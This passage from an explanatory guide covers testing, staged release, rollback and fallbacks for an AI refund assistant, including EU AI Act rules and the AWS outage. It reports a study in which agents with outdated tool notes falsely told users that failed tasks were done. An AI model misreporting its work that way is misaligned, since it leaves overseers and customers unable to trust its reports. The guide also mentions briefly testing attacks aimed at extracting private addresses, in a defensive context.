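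A manufacturer can plan to retrain its own model every year and release it only if it still finds enough tumours. It can hardly promise this for a hosted model that the supplier may replace under the same name, so it would need to use a fixed version or run its own copy. A plan for updating the AI also wouldn't cover changes outside the AI. In the Scottish breast-screening test, recalls rose sharply after an upgrade to the X-ray machines, even though the AI stayed the same. The hospital has to notice such changes and tell the manufacturer.

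The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment of a "high-risk" system after a *substantial modification*. High-risk systems include AI for hiring, education and critical infrastructure. A modification is substantial if the original safety assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. A customer who makes such a modification takes on the legal duties of a provider.

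CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys software to rank job applicants. The vendor replaces the software's language model with a newer one, and the accuracy of the rankings changes significantly. Whether this counts as a substantial modification depends partly on whether the vendor's original assessment allowed for the replacement. The retailer should ask about this before buying, because otherwise it may not learn whether anyone has reassessed the new version.

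Another of CERRE's examples shows how a lawful update to one AI can make another less safe. A hospital uses one AI to estimate the risk of surgery, and a second AI uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm about a patient after the operation. The maker of the first AI improves it under a plan that its assessment already covers, so the change probably isn't substantial. But the estimates now mean something slightly different, and the second AI may miss patients who are getting worse. The vendors may not have tested the two systems together, so the hospital has to arrange that testing.

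The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed them. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the rules for uses such as hiring will apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products that already need safety approval follow in 2028. *Article 96* of the amended Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification.

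Providers of general-purpose models, such as the one behind the refund assistant, have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. The Commission's non-binding guidelines on these duties also cover modified models, according to Technology's Legal Edge in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers, according to The Next Web (August 2026).

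Abraham and Bucknall note that these duties mainly concern the model, while many changes affect the filters, system prompts and routing around it. They propose a full re-evaluation when a new dangerous ability appears or refusals shift greatly, new documentation when behaviour drifts measurably, and a public log of every change to a filter or system prompt. With such a log, the shop would know when to rerun its injury test. Suppliers could still tune their models to the reference tests, and Abraham and Bucknall don't specify how large a shift must be to trigger a re-evaluation.

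The refund assistant is probably not a high-risk system, so the Act's rules on substantial modification wouldn't require the shop to retest it. But if the shop used the same hosted model to rank job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, even though neither the shop nor the supplier had altered the model.

### Safety checks for the refund assistant

The shop should decide in advance who can approve each kind of change. The approver should be someone who would have to deal with the harm if the decision is wrong. Any clerk who tests the new version should be able to raise a concern and have it examined before release. The shop should hide some of the safety cases from the engineers who choose between versions, as it does with the cases set aside when adjusting a prompt. When two changes arrive together, the shop should test them together, and both approvers must agree.

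| Kind of change | Safety checks to repeat | Who may approve |
|---|---|---|
| New hosted model | Every claim that relies on the model's judgement, all past attacks, and cases with pressure to meet a target | Assistant team and head of the refund desk |
| Edit to the assistant's instructions | Every claim that relies on the model's judgement | Assistant team, with a second reader |
| Shift in the hourly probes, or new serving software | Past attacks, private addresses and injury reports; everything that relies on the model if any result gets worse | Assistant team |
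| New version or description of the payment tool | Refund limits, double payments and hidden instructions | Finance |
| New refund policy | Test questions on the changed rules, and injury reports | Legal department |
| New fraud classifier | Wrong refusals by region and type of customer | Data team and head of the refund desk |
| Urgent security repair | Refund limits and private addresses before release; the other affected claims within days | Engineer on call, with a review the next working day |
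| New country or language | Every claim, with the exact parts that customers there will use | Legal department and head of the refund desk |

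## Releasing changes in stages and recovering from bad ones

A new version of the refund assistant can pass every test and still make mistakes with real customers, because the stored test cases cover only what the shop has already seen. The shop can limit the damage by first running the new version on real requests without sending customers its answers, then using it for a small share of customers before releasing it to everyone.

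| Stage | Who gets the new version's answers | What it can reveal | What it misses or reveals late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Nobody | Different decisions on today's requests, slow or failed calls | How customers respond |
| Staged release | A small share of customers | Complaints, abandoned conversations, payment errors | Rare harms, faults that need full load |
| Full release | Everyone | Rare harms, faults under load | Fraud, which can take months to surface |

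### Shadow runs

In a *shadow run*, the harness sends a copy of each real request to the new version and stores its answer, while the customer gets the old version's answer. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* reports that the company does shadow runs for more than 75% of its critical online uses of machine learning.

Shadow runs can expose faults that isolated tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested upgrades to a simulated robot's skills, some with planted faults. Isolated tests caught about 60% of the regressions detected, and shadow runs caught the other 40%. Only the shadow runs caught upgrades that retried actions too often, because the problem depended on live timing. The researchers chose the faults, so the split would be different for a shop.

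A shadow run can't show how a conversation with the new version would have continued. If the new version asks for a photo of the kettle and the old one doesn't, the customer never sees the question.

The shadow copy must not be able to make real payments. If it has a working payment key, both versions may pay the same refund, and a customer owed $60 would get $120. Unique refund references won't prevent this if the two versions create different ones. Google's *Canarying Releases* similarly warns that artificial test traffic could cause a billing system to charge real customers. An instruction in the prompt is too weak a safeguard, so the engineer removes the key and connects a dummy payment tool. The shadow copy must also be unable to send real emails, book real collections or write to a memory that both versions share.

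### Staged release

Engineers often call a staged release a *canary*. In Google's example, a new version that fails 20% of requests gets 5% of the traffic, which raises the failure rate for the whole service by only one percentage point. An increase that small could be mistaken for random variation, so the shop has to count failures separately for each version. It should also compare the two versions over the same days, because a difference between this week and last week could be partly due to a sale or a postal strike.

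Each customer should stay with one version. Otherwise, someone who returns the next day with a photo may continue a conversation that the other version began. Google strongly advises testing one change at a time. *Canary analysis* (Davidovich and Chamley, 2019) suggests a rehearsal in which the "new" version is identical to the old one, so any alarm is false.

A new version can also look better than it is. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, describes outages at CloudKitchens, a company that processes food orders, after changes to a data format. The new version had fewer errors than the old one because only the new version could read the new format. CloudKitchens now also tracks whether orders go through from start to finish. For the shop, the equivalent measure is the share of claims that end in the right payment.

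### What a small share can detect

A retailer with 100,000 refund requests a day might send 1% of them, or 1,000, to a new version of its AI system. If the old version fails on 1% of requests, an equally reliable new version would fail about 10 times a day in that group. A new version that fails on 3% would fail about 30 times. An equally reliable version would reach 30 failures by chance on fewer than one day in a million. An alarm set at 20 failures would catch the higher failure rate on the first day 98% of the time and would go off falsely about one day in 300.

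A harm that affects one request in 10,000 is much harder to detect, because the retailer would expect one case every ten days. Suppose it sees none. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean requests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To exclude a rate of *p* or higher with 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3 / *p*.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For a harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 requests, it requires 30,000 requests without that harm, or 30 days at 1,000 requests a day. The rule is a close approximation. For no events in 3,000 trials, it gives a limit of 0.001, and *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives an exact limit of 0.000998.

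"Clean" means that someone would have noticed the harm. If the retailer notices only half of the cases in time, it needs 60,000 requests.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a changed prompt 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. At this retailer, that means 5,000 to 20,000 requests. If a harm never appears in that sample, the retailer can rule out rates above about 1 in 1,700 for the smallest sample and 1 in 6,700 for the largest. This is enough to catch broken formats and annoyed customers, but not to rule out a harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 requests. Detecting small changes in common outcomes also takes large samples. In an older example, Uber needed about 18,000 users to rule out, with 90% confidence, a 3% drop in a measure that averaged around 0.8.

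### When to rely on tests or hard limits instead

Widening the release shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of customers harmed during the test. If the true rate of harm is 1 in 10,000, then 30,000 requests will harm about three customers, whether they take 30 days at 1% of traffic or seven hours at 100%. Staged release is therefore a reasonable way to check for a rare harm only if the company can wait for 3/*p* requests and could accept about three cases.

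With about 100 requests a day, the shop would need 300 days of full traffic, or 82 years at 1%, which is usually too long to wait. It can learn faster by testing the requests that are most likely to go wrong. Suppose one request in 100 is an attempt to get another customer's address, and the assistant gives in to one attempt in 100. That is one leak per 10,000 requests overall, but by the rule of three the shop now needs only 300 attack messages without a leak. The 500 it sent without a leak before launch would limit the overall rate to about 6 in 100,000. This works only if the test attacks resemble real ones, and attackers keep inventing new ones.

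If even one case of a harm is unacceptable, the shop needs a hard limit in ordinary code. If no simple rule can describe the harm, a clerk can approve each of the new version's actions. At 20 requests a day, this is practical during a staged release.

### Evidence that staged release prevents failures

Most of the evidence comes from companies describing their own systems. Dauginis and Chen say that bad releases had caused well over 75% of CloudKitchens' outages, and that staged release blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025. After improvements, it caught 82% more bad releases than in the previous quarter, while the number of staged releases grew by 28%. The number caught per staged release therefore rose by about 42%, though this may be partly because engineers wrote more bad code. In 2019, the navigation company Waze estimated that staged release could prevent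 a quarter of its incidents, according to Davidovich and Chamley.

None of these companies randomly assigned changes to staged or all-at-once release to compare the results. Qin and colleagues' simulation compared a robot that installed every upgrade directly with one whose upgrades went through checks, shadow runs and monitoring. Unsafe upgrades went live in 60% of final rounds with direct installation and in none with the safeguards. Task success was 67.4% with the safeguards and 72.9% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

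The main reason to release changes in stages is that a fault reaching 1% of customers does a hundredth of the damage per hour that it would do if it reached all of them. This helps only if someone notices the fault and can stop it.

### Recovering from a bad release

Suppose the shop switches every customer to a new model on Tuesday, and on Thursday a clerk finds that it has been paying for parcels still in transit.

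1. **Stop the spread.** The engineer on call switches off automatic payments, along with any queued retries. The shop should have decided beforehand who may do this, so that nobody has to find a manager first.
2. **Switch to a tested fallback.** This may be the old model or clerks. A fallback that nobody has tried for a year may no longer work, so the shop should send it some real claims every month.
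3. **Identify the change.** The engineer lists every part that changed since the last good day and reruns the failed claims with a dummy payment tool, restoring half of the old parts at a time. If one of eight changes is responsible, three rounds will find it.
4. **Repair the affected cases.** The log should show which version handled each claim, so that the shop can find customers who never complained.
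5. **Add a test.** The failed claims join the daily test cases.

The fourth step takes the most work. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent has read or concluded, which engineers can always delete, from what it has changed in the world. Looking up an order changes nothing. If the assistant wrongly refused a refund, the shop can pay the customer. If it gave a refund by mistake, the shop can ask the customer to return the money or accept the loss. If it revealed someone's address, nobody can undo that, so the shop can only warn the person and meet any legal duty to report it.

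### Why going back can fail

The old version may no longer exist. If the supplier has retired the previous model, the shop needs a different fallback.

Even if engineers can switch back to the old model, material that the new one produced may remain in use. For example, stored replies can keep reaching customers, and claims that the new model wrongly approved may enter a fraud classifier's training data as honest ones. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* therefore recommends a tested recovery package with the previous settings, tool versions and routing, and the steps for restoring memory. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes an agent memory that saves a complete snapshot at every change so that engineers can restore an earlier one, but restoring it doesn't reverse effects on outside services. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026),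 a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, calls rollback the rarest capability.

Qin and colleagues found in a simulation that about 80% of rollbacks returned the robot to a safe, working state. They estimated that this would fall to 58% if nobody checked before an upgrade whether the robot could recover from it.

### Agents that remember the old tool

An agent's notes about its tools can make a rollback dangerous. Suppose version 4 of the payment tool takes amounts in cents, and the assistant saves a note saying so. The shop then returns to version 3, which takes dollars. The assistant follows its note and requests 6,000 for the $60 kettle, which version 3 treats as $6,000.

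In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested six models for this kind of mistake, using small calendar, task-list and mail services. Each agent first completed a task successfully. The researchers then changed one detail, such as renaming the field "attendees" to "guests", and gave the agent a similar task. The service accepted outdated calls without an error, so an event could end up with no participants. The researchers ran every change in both directions, so the results also apply to going back to an older version.

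When the documentation didn't explain what a value meant, agents with no earlier experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, those with valid experience in 100%, and those with outdated experience in 23%. With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88–100% of tasks, depending on the kind of change, and agents with outdated experience in 26–49%. The experienced agents had largely stopped looking things up. In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done.

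The problem also appeared when the agents kept their experience in memory files, retrieved notes or saved scripts, though it was smaller there than when the earlier task was still in the conversation. Telling agents that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. Two other instructions, added to the request itself, did more:

| Instruction | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
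|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| Read the documentation first | 99% | 25% |
| Check the stored result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

Checking the result more than doubled the number of model calls. It is also less useful for payments than for calendars, because the money has already gone by the time the agent checks. A precaution that needs fewer model calls is to delete notes about a tool whenever it is upgraded or rolled back. Xu and colleagues didn't test this as a remedy, but it should make the agent perform like agents without experience, which did much better than those with outdated notes.

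The services were artificial, and none of the six models was a flagship Claude, GPT or Gemini. Memory also doesn't always hurt. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), it cut outdated calls by Qwen 3.6 27B from 3.67 to 2.05 per task, although calls by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 2.38 to 2.76. One possible reason the two studies differ is that agents in *ScrambleToolBench* could see when an old command had stopped working. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) notes that few systems check a tool's version before reusing a stored way of calling it.

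### Choosing a fallback

| Fallback | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Second supplier's model | Can handle most claims | Needs its own prompt and tests, and may share a cloud provider with the first |
| Own open-weight model | No supplier can withdraw it | Chips cost money while idle and may be unavailable in an outage |
| Simple rules | Cheap and predictable | Cover few claims, and fraudsters can learn them |
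| Clerks | Can judge unusual claims | At ten minutes each, 100 claims take 17 hours of work |
| Refusing to act | No wrong payments | Customers wait, and legal deadlines may pass |

The shop's clerks are its best first fallback because they already know the policy. The retailer with 100,000 requests would need about 2,000 people working eight-hour days to handle them, so it has to keep a second model ready.

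### When two suppliers fail together

Suppose each of two suppliers is down 0.5% of the time. If their failures are independent, they are down together 0.0025% of the time. But if both depend on a cloud service that is down 0.1% of the time, they are down together about 40 times as often.

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, shows how this can happen. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, it began in Northern Virginia at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and ended at 2:20 p.m. the next day. Two copies of a program that maintains network addresses interfered with each other, which emptied the address record for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on. The outage disrupted Amazon's own video and music streaming and, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*, disabled the messaging app Signal for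 hours. A customer who had chosen two of the affected services as backups for each other would have lost both.

Several of the fallbacks in the table would have had trouble too. Servers that were already running stayed healthy, but new ones failed to start for hours, so a shop that planned to start its own model only in an emergency might not have been able to. Amazon Connect, a call-centre service, also failed. Callers heard busy tones and some staff couldn't sign in, so clerks couldn't have taken over by phone. Customers in other regions could also be affected, because one data service relied on Northern Virginia to check certain logins.

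Automatic recovery made the problems worse. Health checks kept removing working equipment until engineers switched off part of the automation. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate users because a subsystem returned invalid responses. The site's designers had planned only for that subsystem failing to respond.

The shop should therefore ask each supplier which cloud and region it uses, and check the same for its own harness, login system and phone line. The fallback should run somewhere else and already be switched on.

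### When to stop and when to continue

A shop doesn't always have to shut down a faulty assistant completely. If a clerk costs $5 per claim and a wrong refund costs $60, automatic refunds are worth continuing only while fewer than one in 12 is wrong. If the error is a leaked address that costs $10,000, the limit is one leak in 2,000 claims. Nobody knows the error rate in the first hour of an incident, so the shop should pause the actions it can't easily reverse.

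The assistant can meanwhile answer questions about the policy and collect details for the clerks. Qian and colleagues propose that when an agent can't do its job, it should say so, avoid unsupported claims and offer a next step. For example, the assistant could tell the customer that it can't pay refunds now and that a clerk will reply by noon tomorrow. AWS made a similar choice during its outage, slowing background jobs to protect requests that users were waiting for.

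The shop should stop the assistant entirely if any reply could reveal private data, if the hard limits aren't working, or if the log has failed, because without the log nobody could find the affected customers.

### Limits outside the model

The shop already uses ordinary code to block any refund above the price of the order. It can also send refunds over $200 to a clerk and pause all payments once the day's total reaches $10,000. All three limits still apply when the model, a prompt or a tool changes. In the example with cents and dollars, the price limit would block the $6,000 payment, whatever the assistant had written in its notes.

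These limits add work for clerks and delay some refunds. If 3% of claims exceed $200, clerks have to handle three more a day. At an average of $60, a normal day's refunds come to at most $6,000, but a rush after Christmas could reach the daily limit and hold up honest claims until someone in finance raises it. The limits also don't catch small errors. A hundred wrong refunds of $60 would pass all three rules, and so would a payment of 60 cents instead of $60.

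The code that enforces a limit can also change. Ideally, the payment company enforces the limit on the daily total under a separate login, so that a faulty harness update can't remove it. After its outage, AWS is adding a comparable limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

Limiting access works in a similar way. *AURA* (2026) describes AI agents that look for problems in recommender systems. The agents can read the company's data but not alter it, they write code only in an isolated copy, and a named person is responsible for every change that goes live. The paper is the engineers' account of their own practice and does not compare their system with one that lacks these limits.

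### What to ask of suppliers

Notice of a model's retirement is most useful if the old and new versions are both available long enough to switch and, if necessary, switch back. Testing and releasing a new model takes the shop 18 days. If it wants to be able to go back for 30 days after that, it needs both versions for 48 days. A 60-day notice period covers this only if the successor is available within the first 12 days, ideally when the notice arrives.

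The contract should also require the supplier to disclose incidents. AWS commits to publishing a summary after failures with broad and significant customer impact, and to keeping it available for at least five years. A fault that spoils 0.8% of answers, as Anthropic's misrouting did at first, might never meet such a threshold. The shop should ask for private notice of smaller faults, including their start and end times and the IDs of the affected requests, so that it can correct those customers' claims.

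A small shop has little power to negotiate such terms, but it can compare what suppliers publish before choosing one. If no supplier offers enough time to go back, the shop can leave more of the refund decision to its own rules and clerks.
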